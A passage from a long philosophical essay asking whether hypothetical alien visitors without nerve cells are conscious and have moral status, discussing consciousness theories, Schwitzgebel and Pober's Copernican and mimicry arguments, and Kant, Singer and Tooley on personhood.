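A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70 per cent accuracy using those at the front, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the frontal signal is real, but it was brief and left out much of what people saw. The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theorists, who hold that the workspace has to update when a picture disappears. The lack of lasting synchrony is an equal problem for integrated information theorists, who hold that the connections within a network specify the experience. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*,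 a later review, notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data.

Each theory has a general core, the workspace or integrated information, and a claim about where in the human brain to find it. Ferrante and colleagues tested the claims about location because the cores are hard to test directly, and they acknowledge that theorists could change the location and keep the core. This is the more important limit for questions about the visitors, because they have no cortex and only the cores could apply to them.

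In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in non-human primates and mice. This will add some variety to the evidence, but mice also have nerve cells and can't describe what they saw.

### Clusters of signs

We could also improve our tests for consciousness before choosing a theory. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house, and each time her brain activity changed as it did in healthy volunteers. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state because she failed the usual bedside tests, which require a visible response. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results, so we have to decide which to trust.

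Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne, in "The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness" (2010), propose treating consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature however people draw its boundaries. Researchers begin with ordinary signs of consciousness, such as reports and deliberate actions, and look for other features that accompany them in clear cases. If many of these features reliably occur together, something underlying them probably explains why. Researchers can then use the whole cluster to judge unclear cases, and give less weight to any sign that repeatedly conflicts with the rest, including the signs they started from. Andy Mckilliam defends this kind of reasoning in "Natural Kind Reasoning in Consciousness Science" (2024), as an alternative to testing ready-made theories against one another.

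Thermometers developed in much this way. People began with what felt hot or cold and made instruments that mostly agreed with those sensations. Then they came to trust the instruments over their hands, since lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Eventually they measured the temperature of molten iron, which nobody could check by touch.

Learning to link two events separated by a gap in time may be a sign of consciousness. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air into one eye. When the puff came before the tone ended, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When the puff came half a second or more after the tone ended, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) later found that some patients diagnosed as vegetative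 could learn across such a gap, and that those who did were more likely to recover.

Honeybees can also learn across a gap, but that alone is weak evidence. Birch, in "The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness" (2022), suggests looking for several such abilities in bees, including quickly unlearning a rule when it reverses and linking what they see with what they smell or touch. Researchers could then present stimuli in ways that make them unconscious for humans, and check whether the bees lose all of these abilities at once. If they do, the abilities probably depend on one underlying thing in bees, as they seem to in us. We could run similar tests on the visitors. But someone who believes R₂ can accept any result and say that the visitors have an unconscious counterpart of our cluster. Physicists came to understand what heat is, which helped with thermometers, but we have no comparable understanding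 of consciousness.

### Whether a method can be neutral

Researchers need tests to check their theories of consciousness, but need theories to choose the tests. Chopra credits Bayne, Anil Seth and colleagues with identifying this circularity, and replies that every science begins with a similar one. We start with cases that nearly everyone accepts, such as waking people and dreamless sleepers, and then move on to less certain cases.

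Birch wants neither to rely on a complete theory of consciousness nor to pretend he has none. His approach assumes only that consciously perceiving something helps an animal to do certain things with it. Defenders of many theories, though not all, can accept this. Integrated information theorists don't think that behaviour guarantees consciousness, so they have reason to discount behavioural signs. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mind won't be persuaded that a bee is conscious because it learns quickly. Even asking people what they saw favours theories on which experiences are normally available for report.

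No method therefore seems likely to be neutral between all theories, but a method can be useful without being neutral. A mercury thermometer can show whether a child has a fever, even though it would be a poor way to find out whether mercury expands evenly. Similarly, Birch's tests could help settle a disagreement about bees between two people who accept his assumption. Using them against someone who rejects it would beg the question unless Birch could give her an independent reason to accept it. The human experiments provide some reason, though she may answer that they only show what consciousness does in humans.

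### Starting from evolution

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), Walter Veit argues that researchers should start with what consciousness first did for simple animals instead of starting with humans, whose consciousness he treats as a late and unusual elaboration. An animal has to divide its time and energy between feeding, growing, mating and avoiding predators. Veit calls the difficulty of this problem "pathological complexity" and proposes that consciousness evolved to deal with it, beginning with states that feel good or bad, which let the animal compare very different options.

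Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) found such a trade-off in hermit crabs. They gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs left more readily if the shell was a kind that hermit crabs like less. So something in the crab weighed the shock against the value of the shell, rather than the shock simply triggering an escape reflex.

Veit's approach is promising for the visitors, whatever they are made of, if they evolved and had comparable problems to solve. It also treats pain and pleasure, rather than talk and self-reflection, as the central human features. But it still relies on evidence from humans. We think making trade-offs has something to do with feeling because it does in our own case. A navigation program also trades time against tolls, and as far as anyone knows it feels nothing about either. So someone could agree with Veit about every trade-off hermit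 crabs make and still doubt that they feel anything.

### Suspending judgement

The philosopher Tom McClelland recommends agnosticism about machine consciousness, meaning that we should neither affirm nor deny that a machine could be conscious. He holds that we should believe only what the evidence supports, and that our evidence about consciousness comes from humans. We can extend this evidence to some other animals, but it supports neither answer for sophisticated AI, and he doesn't expect that to change soon.

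The same caution need not leave each of us agnostic about other people, even though I have introspected only one mind, which is an even narrower sample than one species. Other people share nearly all of my background features, so R₁ and R₂ imply the same thing about them and I don't have to choose between the rules. An octopus has nerve cells and a distant ancestor in common with me, and fewer of the plausible rules conflict about it than about a computer, where conflict is widespread. The boundary beyond which human evidence can't settle the question isn't precise, but the visitors, who are alive but have no nerve cells, would be somewhere near it.

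Agnosticism also differs from Block's even odds. Someone who thinks a coin is fair knows something about it. McClelland's position is closer to that of someone who has never seen the coin, and that position seems to describe our situation with the visitors better.

### Begging the question, or going beyond the evidence

In *An Argument Against Every General Theory of Consciousness* (2018), Schwitzgebel argued that anyone who proposes a theory of consciousness for all possible minds claims too much.

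1. There is no decisive argument against panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, even a hydrogen ion alone in deep space.
2. There is no decisive argument against the view that only beings with a sophisticated grasp of their own minds are conscious, which might exclude dogs and infants.
3. Every general theory implies that at least one of these views is false.
4. So anyone who accepts a general theory rejects some view against which there is no decisive argument.

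Both views sound absurd, but Schwitzgebel thinks that every well-developed general theory has some absurd consequence, and that each of these views has something in its favour. If consciousness is a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, we might expect to find it almost everywhere. If we don't want to attribute consciousness to ever simpler organisms and eventually to the hydrogen ion, the ability to represent one's own mind is one of the more natural cutoffs. Readers who find both views too extreme can replace them with milder ones, such as the view that some near-future machines are conscious and the view that only animals like mammals and birds are.

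Schwitzgebel concludes that general theories "inevitably beg the question against, or at best indecisively argue against" some live rival. His argument supports only the second, milder charge. A theorist who offers a doubter independent but inconclusive evidence hasn't begged the question. A commenter on the post objected that demanding decisive refutations is unfair, since people can protect almost any view from them. Schwitzgebel answered that he was happy to ask only what is reasonable overall, and that the range of live theories would still be extremely wide. That is probably true, but it makes his complaint about overconfidence rather than begging the question.

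The charge of begging the question has more force under Fischer and Pendergraft's stricter standard, which requires evidence that also counts against the doubter's rival view. For example, people under deep anaesthesia usually report afterwards that they experienced nothing. A workspace theorist can explain this, but so can a panpsychist, who may say that the particles in the patient's brain kept their tiny experiences while the patient had none. The workspace theorist therefore needs a reason to reject panpsychism other than her own theory's fit with the human data.

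Starting from human evidence doesn't beg the question on either standard. People who think that the visitors are conscious can accept every result from every human laboratory. The reasoning goes wrong when somebody adds a rule about beings unlike us and presents it as one of those results. For example, someone might argue that the visitors probably feel nothing because research has never found an experience without nerve cells. But we have never studied a being without nerve cells that might have had an experience and could have convinced us that it did. We would have found no such experiences whether or not they exist, so our not finding any is hardly evidence that they don't. The functionalist argument that a workspace has always been enough for experience has the same weakness, since every workspace whose owner could tell us about an experience was made of nerve cells.

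If the visitors have scientists, we could get some of the missing evidence. Suppose that long before they met us, they had a word for what a burn is like and wondered whether other species felt anything similar. Suppose too that their experiments linked this word to the same X that ours had linked to "conscious", although their bodies have no nerve cells. Like Block's machine, they could not have learned this way of talking from us. A believer in R₂ could reply that X produces such talk in any creature, with or without experience. But then she should explain why she takes the talk to be a sign of experience in our own case.

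## The argument that humans are unlikely to be special

Experiments on people can't show whether a being without nerve cells has experiences, because two rules for which beings are conscious can give the same answer for every human but different answers for such a being. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober instead ask how lucky we would have to be for our species to be an exception if most intelligent species in the universe felt nothing.

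Cosmologists reason in a similar way. According to the Copernican principle, named after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the cosmos, we should assume that we don't occupy a special place in the universe until evidence shows otherwise. On a small scale, our place is special, because most of space is close to a vacuum and the surface of the Earth is unusually good at supporting life. So cosmologists apply the principle at the scale of galaxies, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. If they found that galaxies thinned out at the same rate in every direction from ours, they would have a reason to give it up.

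In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) extend the principle to minds: "Among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness." This is also a default assumption, which would no longer apply if, for example, we had a well-supported theory that experience requires nerve cells like ours.

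A being is behaviourally sophisticated, in their sense, if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, complex communication and complex cooperation. They describe aliens who build devices to extract and store food, dodge threats well in advance, and carry out projects that succeed only if several individuals who are far apart do the right things at the right times. An observer could establish all this from a distance without knowing whether the aliens felt anything. Biologists already talk about the goals and communication of bacteria and birch trees without implying that a birch has experiences. Our visitors build ships and keep agreements, so they clearly qualify as behaviourally sophisticated.

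Schwitzgebel and Pober set their standard at roughly human level because they want one that almost anyone would accept as sufficient for consciousness. They don't claim it is necessary, so a jellyfish might be conscious too. When an interviewer for Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness* suggested that the standard covertly described humans, Schwitzgebel answered that it openly describes a set of advanced abilities and leaves out our two arms, two legs and upright gait.

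An outcome can be improbable without being special. Any particular sequence of five cards has less than a one in three hundred million chance of being dealt, but only some sequences, such as the top five spades in descending order, would make us suspect the dealer. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that such a hand stands out because it wins, is striking, or can be described so briefly. They think consciousness stands out in a similar way, since many philosophers regard it as the basis of moral status or the main source of meaning in life. Having ten fingers doesn't stand out like this, so the principle gives us no reason to expect that most intelligent aliens have ten fingers.

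### A thousand species

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a draft from May 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel use this principle to argue that consciousness is "substrate flexible", meaning that it can occur in different physical materials and structures. Flexibility comes in degrees. A cup can be made of glass or ceramic but not air. They count two substrates as substantially different if their basic chemical building blocks differ, for instance if one organism uses amino acids that the other lacks.

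1. Over its lifetime, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

The third premise entails the conclusion by itself. The other two matter because they are part of the case for it.

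The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand species would be one per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was about a billion times higher, at more than one technological civilization per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's life. Nobody has detected another civilization, so the estimates depend on indirect considerations, such as how early life appeared on Earth and how long it took to produce technology. The paper that supplied the median is titled "The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare", and Schwitzgebel told Nautilus that the view that we are alone in the observable universe is a respectable minority opinion.

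They support the second premise with chemistry. Life on Earth builds its large molecules on chains of carbon, and attaches other elements, mainly oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulfur, to give the parts of a chain different properties. These elements alone allow about 10⁵⁴ possible sets of amino acids. Ours seems to be close to the best for making proteins, but a partial search by Sean Brown and colleagues (2023) found thousands of others just as good in certain respects.

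Other organisms could also use other elements. Frances Arnold's laboratory got a bacterial protein to form bonds between carbon and silicon, which life on Earth isn't known to do unaided. In sulfuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, most elements form fewer stable compounds than they do in water, but silicon forms many more. Life there might use carbon chains with silicon attached. Life based on chains of silicon itself is much less likely, because those chains form only in extreme cold, whereas silicon needs high temperatures to bond with the other elements that would make the chains useful. Janusz Petkowski and colleagues (2020) call such life "almost certainly impossible".

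Perhaps exotic life could exist but never become more complex than slime. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that a sophisticated organism needs billions of specialized cells, or something equivalent, including some that send signals quickly and change how they respond as the organism learns. Life without membranes might never develop these. But bacteria, fungi and plants all signal without neurons, and Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could support fast, adaptable signalling.

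Making either of the first two premises more plausible tends to make the other less so. Assuming only one sophisticated species per billion galaxies makes the first premise safer. But if sophisticated life is that rare, the conditions for it may be very strict, possibly because only one chemistry works. If there are a trillion such species, the second premise is easier to believe, but the first becomes a much stronger claim.

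### How lucky we would be

Pober and Schwitzgebel say that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of sophisticated species were, and less so if 20 per cent were. They don't calculate any further, but we can. Let the wide view be that all thousand species are conscious, and the narrow view that only a fraction f of them are. If we can treat ourselves as a random draw from the thousand, then

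Pr(we are conscious | wide view) / Pr(we are conscious | narrow view) = 1/f.

Suppose someone initially gives the wide view a probability of 10 per cent and the narrow view 90 per cent. The table shows the probabilities she should end up with.

| Share conscious on the narrow view | Number of species | Our chance of being among them | Her new probability for the wide view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
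| 2% | 20 | 1 in 50 | 85% |
| 20% | 200 | 1 in 5 | 36% |

The argument is strong against the idea that we alone are conscious, but fairly weak against the idea that a fifth of the species are. This matters because the conclusion is about substrates. Suppose a fifth of the thousand species share our chemistry. Someone could then say that only those two hundred are conscious without implying that we are very lucky. The argument from luck only works well if chemistry like ours is rare among sophisticated species, which is a stronger claim than the second premise.

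Pober and Schwitzgebel offer two further reasons to think that the conscious species wouldn't all share our substrate. First, they argue that any division between conscious and nonconscious sophisticated species should match some important difference in what they can do, and they see no reason why every species with a different chemistry should lack an important ability. Second, they think we should apply the Copernican attitude to our substrate itself. We have no evidence that, of the materials that can support sophisticated life, only ours can support experience.

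The conclusion rules out less than it may seem to. In *Neurons Aren't Special* (2024), Schwitzgebel wrote that he knew of no influential theorist who thinks consciousness depends on specific details of neurons, such as RNA and calcium ions. The conclusion is also compatible with Seth's view that only living things are conscious, and with the "biological requirement" in Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that a conscious being must have biological states.

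It also doesn't follow that any particular species is conscious. To support that further claim, Schwitzgebel and Pober defend Default Liberalism, the view that we may attribute consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated being unless we have specific grounds for doubt. We might have such grounds if the aliens never seemed to learn anything new, or if they turned out to be hollow or made of solid wood. We know of nothing like this about the visitors, so by default we may conclude that their burns hurt.

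### Choosing the comparison

The answer may depend on what we compare humans with. Among things that contain carbon, including lumps of coal, we are obviously special with respect to consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that Copernican reasoning applies only where we lack evidence to the contrary. We know that we differ from coal in this respect, but we don't know whether we differ from sophisticated aliens.

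This condition excludes some overly broad comparisons, but it gives no reason against choosing a narrower one. Someone who thinks that nerve cells matter can say that we are nothing special among sophisticated beings with nerve cells. We lack direct evidence about aliens with nerve cells too, so her principle meets the same condition, and it implies nothing about the visitors. She has no reason yet to accept the broader principle, though she needn't deny it.

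The condition may also let the principle apply too widely. Schwitzgebel himself has argued that nobody has a decisive case against the view that everything is conscious. If we are ignorant about bacteria, by Copernican reasoning we should start by assuming that we aren't special among living things and that many bacteria have experiences. Schwitzgebel and Pober can answer that our evidence about bacteria is good enough to override this assumption, even if it isn't decisive. But then people who disagree about bacteria will also disagree about where the principle applies.

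### Only conscious beings can ask

A more serious objection is that luck may have nothing to do with it. *Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness*, a 2020 blog post, explains why its author gave up a similar argument. However few materials can support consciousness, every conscious being will find that it is made of one of them. Our own case is therefore not evidence that most materials can support consciousness, as it would be if we had picked a material at random, organized it like a brain and found that it was conscious. The post compares the mistake to inferring that most planets are habitable from the fact that ours is.

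Schwitzgebel and Pober consider this objection in terms of "observers". Cosmologists already qualify the Copernican principle by saying that our position must be one where observers can exist. If only conscious beings count as observers, the corresponding principle compares us only with other conscious beings, and Schwitzgebel and Pober admit that it is then "useless for our purposes". If any behaviourally sophisticated being counts, their principle already includes the qualification. This use of the word is consistent, but someone who makes the objection will ask why we should adopt it when the fact we are trying to explain is that we are conscious.

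In *The Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2020) tries to avoid what he calls a quagmire over the word "consciousness". He imagines 999 unconscious technological species, humans, and one more conscious species that has secretly watched the others. If these observers understood what consciousness depends on, they would see that only humans, out of the thousand species they watched, were conscious. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he gives the observers a consciousness detector. If species after species failed the test and then humans passed, the observers would think something extraordinary was going on.

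They would, but they chose which species to test without knowing the result, and we didn't find out about ourselves that way. The substrate paper doesn't discuss the objection, although its third premise depends on the same principle.

The objection isn't decisive either, because an observation can be evidence even when you couldn't have observed the alternative. Suppose you are one of a thousand volunteers whom experimenters put to sleep. They toss a coin to decide whether to wake everyone or only one volunteer, chosen at random. If you wake up, that is strong evidence that they woke everyone, since otherwise you had only a one in a thousand chance of waking. This is true even though you could never have noticed staying asleep.

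We are like the volunteers in one way. On the narrow view, hundreds of species talk, build ships and perhaps write books about consciousness without being conscious, and humans could have been one of them. An uninhabitable planet, by contrast, has nobody on it to compare with us. But the volunteers knew before they fell asleep that they were taking part, and we had no such earlier point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Some hold that finding yourself in existence should make you favour theories on which more beings like you exist. That rule would justify the figures in the table, but it would also favour any theory on which there are more conscious beings, which seems too easy a way to settle questions in cosmology. Anyone who rejects the rule may have to accept that our being conscious is no evidence for the wide view.

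### Whether behaviour is the right likeness

In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel rejects the popular argument that consciousness is the best explanation of what sophisticated aliens do. He says it begs the question, because that is what a sceptic denies. People also do many complicated things unconsciously, such as keeping their balance while walking. But his own argument starts by grouping beings by their behaviour, so someone who thinks biology matters might say that it begs the question too.

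She could instead group them by their similarity to the human brain. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) treats the human brain as an "anchor point" of known consciousness and compares other systems with it by features such as their dynamics, their feedback loops and how they learn. An alien brain with biological neurons and much the same architecture as ours would be close to us in its potential for consciousness. The visitors would start out far from us by this measure, however well they behave.

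Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that they use behaviour to pick out beings whose consciousness is in question, without assuming that it produces consciousness or guarantees the right inner workings. Their reason for attributing consciousness to these beings is that we would otherwise be inexplicably lucky. A doubter can weigh that reason without first agreeing that the visitors feel anything, so this part of the argument doesn't beg the question, though it may still fail because of the problem about observers.

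The argument also does well on the substitution test. If the visitors are conscious, they can likewise reason that they are probably not special and conclude that humans are conscious, which is compatible with humans concluding the same about them.

The step from luck to Default Liberalism is more vulnerable. It assumes that a difference in consciousness should go with some other important difference, and Pober and Schwitzgebel look for that difference in what a species can do. Someone who thinks nerve cells matter will say that having them is itself the important difference, since even Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that we would have grounds to doubt that something made of solid wood was conscious, whatever it did. They point out that Block and Chalmers, who deny that consciousness is a functional state, still expect it to go with something functionally important in evolved beings. This gives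 the person who thinks nerve cells matter an independent reason to take the step seriously, but she can accept that consciousness does something important in us and still suspect that other species do the same thing without it.

Schwitzgebel thinks she then has to justify her position. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), he imagines two beings that both learn flexibly, describe themselves, cooperate and give up short-term gains for long-term goals, although only one has any experiences. He allows that this is possible, but puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts it. She might reply that she asserts nothing and is suspending judgement, as McClelland recommends. To answer her, the argument has to give a positive reason to believe that the visitors have experiences. The only such reason that doesn't assume behaviour is the relevant similarity is the argument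 from luck.

### Consciousness that isn't like ours

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with critics that no chip could do everything a neuron does, and their argument does not rely on replacing neurons with chips one at a time. If an experience like ours depends on everything neurons do, perhaps only something very like a human brain can have it.

Pober and Schwitzgebel can concede this because they are asking whether a different substrate can support any consciousness at all. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares this to asking whether anything else could fly, rather than whether anything else could fly exactly as an eagle does. Hummingbirds, bats and insects all fly in their own ways. Mollusc nerve cells already differ from ours, and many use the same fibres to send and receive signals. Block treats likeness to humans as the only sufficient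 ground for attributing consciousness to anything else, but Pober and Schwitzgebel think mediocrity is another.

The flight comparison is helpful, but we know what flying is apart from how eagles do it. It isn't clear how different a state could be from ours and still count as consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider Lee's suggestion that aliens might have other, equally important properties in place of consciousness. They reply that the principle could then say that we aren't privileged in having one of these properties. That would save the principle, but it would then give us reason to think that the visitors had something as important as consciousness without giving us any reason to think that their burns felt like anything.

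### Imitations of consciousness

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the default to everything that behaves in a sophisticated way. Suppose a toy says "hello" when a child switches it on. When a person says hello, we can usually infer that she means to greet us. But the toy's makers copied the sound from people, knowing how children would react, so it isn't evidence that the toy means anything.

They call this mimicry, which involves more than resemblance. The monarch butterfly is poisonous, and its colours are a sign of that. The viceroy butterfly has similar colours because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs. A viceroy might also be poisonous, but its colours alone don't show that it is.

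1. When a mimic copies a feature, the feature is not normally enough for us to infer that the mimic has what it indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems copy features that indicate consciousness in humans.
3. So we can't infer from those features that these systems are conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober support their second premise by pointing to how engineers train language models. In the first stage, training strengthens whatever makes a model's output match human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the model would write different things too. Later stages can reward correct answers and successful action, so the models are no longer pure mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that the argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by dealing directly with the world. The argument only removes one reason for thinking that mimics are conscious, and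 does not show that they are unconscious.

Learning the word "hurt" from us doesn't make the visitors mimics, since children also learn it from us and then use it because something hurts. The visitor also pulled back its burned limb, which we didn't teach it to do. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect mimics to be uncommon among aliens because mimicry evolves only under particular conditions. So they would treat an alien and a robot differently even if the two behaved equally well. They agree that if both had everything consciousness requires, both would be conscious. They treat a being's history as evidence of consciousness, but don't claim that it is part of what makes the being conscious.

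The two philosophers disagree about computer chips. In the substrate paper, Pober holds that we should assume a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise. On his view, the thousand species give us such a reason for living tissue with an unfamiliar chemistry, but not for the chips we now use. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires metabolism or any other particular biological process.

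Schwitzgebel thinks we should be open to the possibility of conscious machines. Once we accept that consciousness doesn't need our substrate, he sees no good reason to exclude silicon chips. Anyone who wants to exclude them should argue either that they can't support sophisticated enough behaviour or that something else disqualifies them. Pober would treat an untested material the way we treat granite, which we all assume feels nothing, whereas Schwitzgebel would treat it more like alien tissue, provided it could support the same sort of behaviour.

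## Moral status based on properties that any being could have

Even if the argument from luck works and the visitors' burns really hurt, we would still have to decide whether their pain matters as much as ours, and whether killing a visitor is as bad as killing a human. Many philosophers answer with principles that mention no species. They hold that humans matter because they can reason, or feel, or think about their own future, so anything else that can do the same matters too. These views are called personism.

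### Kant and rational beings

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wanted to find the basic principle of morality without relying on anything we learn by studying people. He argued that if morality isn't an illusion, its law must be "valid not merely for human beings but for all rational beings in general" (Allen Wood's translation).

1. A moral law binds with absolute necessity. You must obey it whatever you happen to want or feel.
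2. The feelings and inclinations of human beings, and any quirks of human reason, are facts that we know only from experience and that could have been different.
3. A rule that depended on these facts would bind only the beings they are true of, and only for as long as they stayed true.
4. So a moral law can't depend on them.
5. So it must come from the concept of a rational being as such, and it binds every rational being.

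If lying were wrong only because people resent it, a pill that removed the resentment would make lying acceptable. Kant would call "don't lie to people who mind" a practical rule, perhaps a useful one, but not a moral law.

Kant therefore denies that humans are the ground of morality, and he gives them very little weight as evidence about it. A good person's example can encourage us, but it can't teach us what goodness is, because we need a standard before we can tell that the person is good. He applies this even to Jesus. But he accepts that we need to know about human beings to apply the moral law to them. Similarly, someone who already knew that she should help the visitors would still have to find out what helps them.

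The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Someone who thinks morality is a set of arrangements humans have made for living together will reject it. Kant supports it by claiming that our ordinary idea of duty already includes this necessity, which a doubter can check. If a visitor borrowed your savings on a promise it never meant to keep, you probably wouldn't forgive it on learning that its species feels no guilt. So Kant doesn't beg the question, although the ordinary idea of duty could be mistaken. He admits that at this stage he has only worked out what duty would be like if it exists.

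Kant held that the law protects every rational being, human or not. Each "exists as end in itself", so we may never treat one merely as a means. That rules out dissecting the visitors, but it doesn't protect a being that can suffer but can't reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it could lead us to mistreat people.

### Interests, persons and substrates

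In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer (1974) argued by comparison with racism and sexism that suffering matters whether or not the sufferer can reason.

1. Racism and sexism are wrong because they give the interests of some people less weight than the like interests of others.
2. What explains this is a general principle, that like interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
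4. Many animals can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to give an animal's suffering less weight than like human suffering just because of the animal's species.

Singer calls this fault speciesism, a word the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970. We can avoid it and still treat beings differently. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, points out that two starving animals of different species may need different food. But suppose a human and a visitor have burns that hurt equally, and we have one dose of a painkiller that works equally well on both. On Singer's principle, their interests give us no reason to prefer the human, and if the visitor's burn hurts more, the visitor should get the dose.

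The second step needs examining. Singer argued that our objection to racism shouldn't depend on everyone being equally clever or capable, since people plainly aren't. But the wrongness of racism also fits a narrower principle, that similar interests of all humans deserve equal weight. Consciousness researchers had the same problem with the rules R₁ and R₂, because every case they could study was human. Ethicists, however, can judge a case without observing it. In *What, if anything, renders all humans morally equal?*, Richard Arneson (1999) describes aliens that look like green slime but behave in complex ways. He says that if they turned out to be rational agents who run their own lives, we would have to include them in our moral principles. Most people would probably agree, which a principle covering only humans can't explain.

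However, the slime and the visitors can all reason, so these cases favour Kant's principle as much as Singer's. To separate the two principles, we could imagine that the visitors keep pets that feel pain but can't reason. Burning one for fun seems wrong for the pet's own sake. That counts against Kant's principle, but it only shows that the pet's pain has some weight, not that it has as much weight as an equal pain of ours.

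Killing can be painless, so Michael Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, asked separately what gives a being a right to life. He used "person" for any being with a serious right to life, and objected to philosophers using "person" and "human being" interchangeably, because this makes a moral question look like a biological one. A simplified version of his argument follows.

1. A being has a right to something only if it has experiences and is capable of wanting that thing.
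2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can want this only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time, and believes that it is one.
4. So only a being with this concept and this belief has a right to life.

Tooley adjusted the account to cover people who are temporarily unconscious, or who don't value their lives because of depression or brainwashing. He also thought that different rights require different capacities. He held that it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it. His account can explain this because a kitten can want a pain to stop but, unlike a visitor who is planning next year's voyage, can't want to have a future.

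Mary Anne Warren defended a similar view in "On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion" (1973), using a case very like ours. A space traveller lands among beings unlike any he has seen, and has to decide whether they are people or something he may eat. Warren thought he should look for consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness, and that checking whether they were human would not help him.

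Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination. It holds that if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status. They compare substrate to skin colour. If another being had exactly your abilities, thoughts and pains, it would be odd to say that its pain counted for less because its chemistry was different.

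This principle applies only to beings whose experiences already match, so Block could accept it and still doubt that anything without our mechanisms has experiences. It also doesn't specify which abilities or experiences give a being moral status. Because the visitors aren't copies of anyone, the principle doesn't settle how much they matter. It only rules out ranking them lower solely because of their chemistry.

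### Humans without the property

All of these views fit the visitors fairly well, at least if the visitors are conscious. They have more trouble with some humans.

| What the being needs | Visitors | Healthy newborn | Adult with the most severe cognitive disability | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant: a rational nature | Has it | Has it, but undeveloped | Apparently lacks it | Lacks it |
| Tooley: a concept of oneself as continuing | Have it | Lacks it | Lacks it | May have it |
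| Singer: the capacity to suffer | Have it, if their burns hurt | Has it | Has it, if conscious | Has it |

No row includes every conscious human and excludes dogs, which is the problem about infants and animals that we met at the start.

Even people who clearly have the property don't have it equally. Arneson supposes that some set of intellectual capacities, X, gives us a higher status than other animals. If having X raises a being's status, why wouldn't having more X raise it further, giving a brilliant person a stronger right not to be killed than a dull one?

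The usual answer is that anyone with enough of the relevant property has full status, and having more makes no difference. John Rawls illustrated this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. This is coherent, but we need a reason for drawing the circle where we do. Suppose the visitors reason far better than we can, and their philosophers draw a smaller circle that includes every visitor and no human. We could reply that our circle marks a real difference in kind, such as being able to think about right and wrong at all, but they could say the same about some ability we can't imagine. A personist can therefore draw a circle that only just includes humans without mentioning them.

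Singer has less trouble here because he compares interests and doesn't rank the beings who have them. Degrees of feeling matter in his theory only because a being that feels more pain has a larger interest in relief.

Some philosophers accept what their theories imply about the hard cases. Tooley concluded that newborn babies have no right to life, and he suspected that our horror at infanticide is a taboo, like earlier generations' reaction to masturbation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, some Kantians accept that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities lack the moral status the rest of us have. They add that we still have reason to treat these people well, since doing so is kind to their families and keeps us from becoming callous, and since we could easily be wrong about what someone is capable of.

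These are good reasons, but the first two are not for the disabled person's own sake. A mother who asks why nobody may experiment on her son won't be satisfied to hear that it would upset her. *Beyond infanticide* raises a related objection, that accounts permitting infanticide also fail to prohibit considerably worse acts. Tooley can at least forbid torturing babies, for the same reason he gives against torturing kittens. But someone who rejects his view because she is sure that killing a baby wrongs the baby isn't begging the question, since she was sure of it before she had any theory of moral status. To answer her, Tooley has to show that her conviction has an unreliable source, and comparing it to a taboo shows only that it might.

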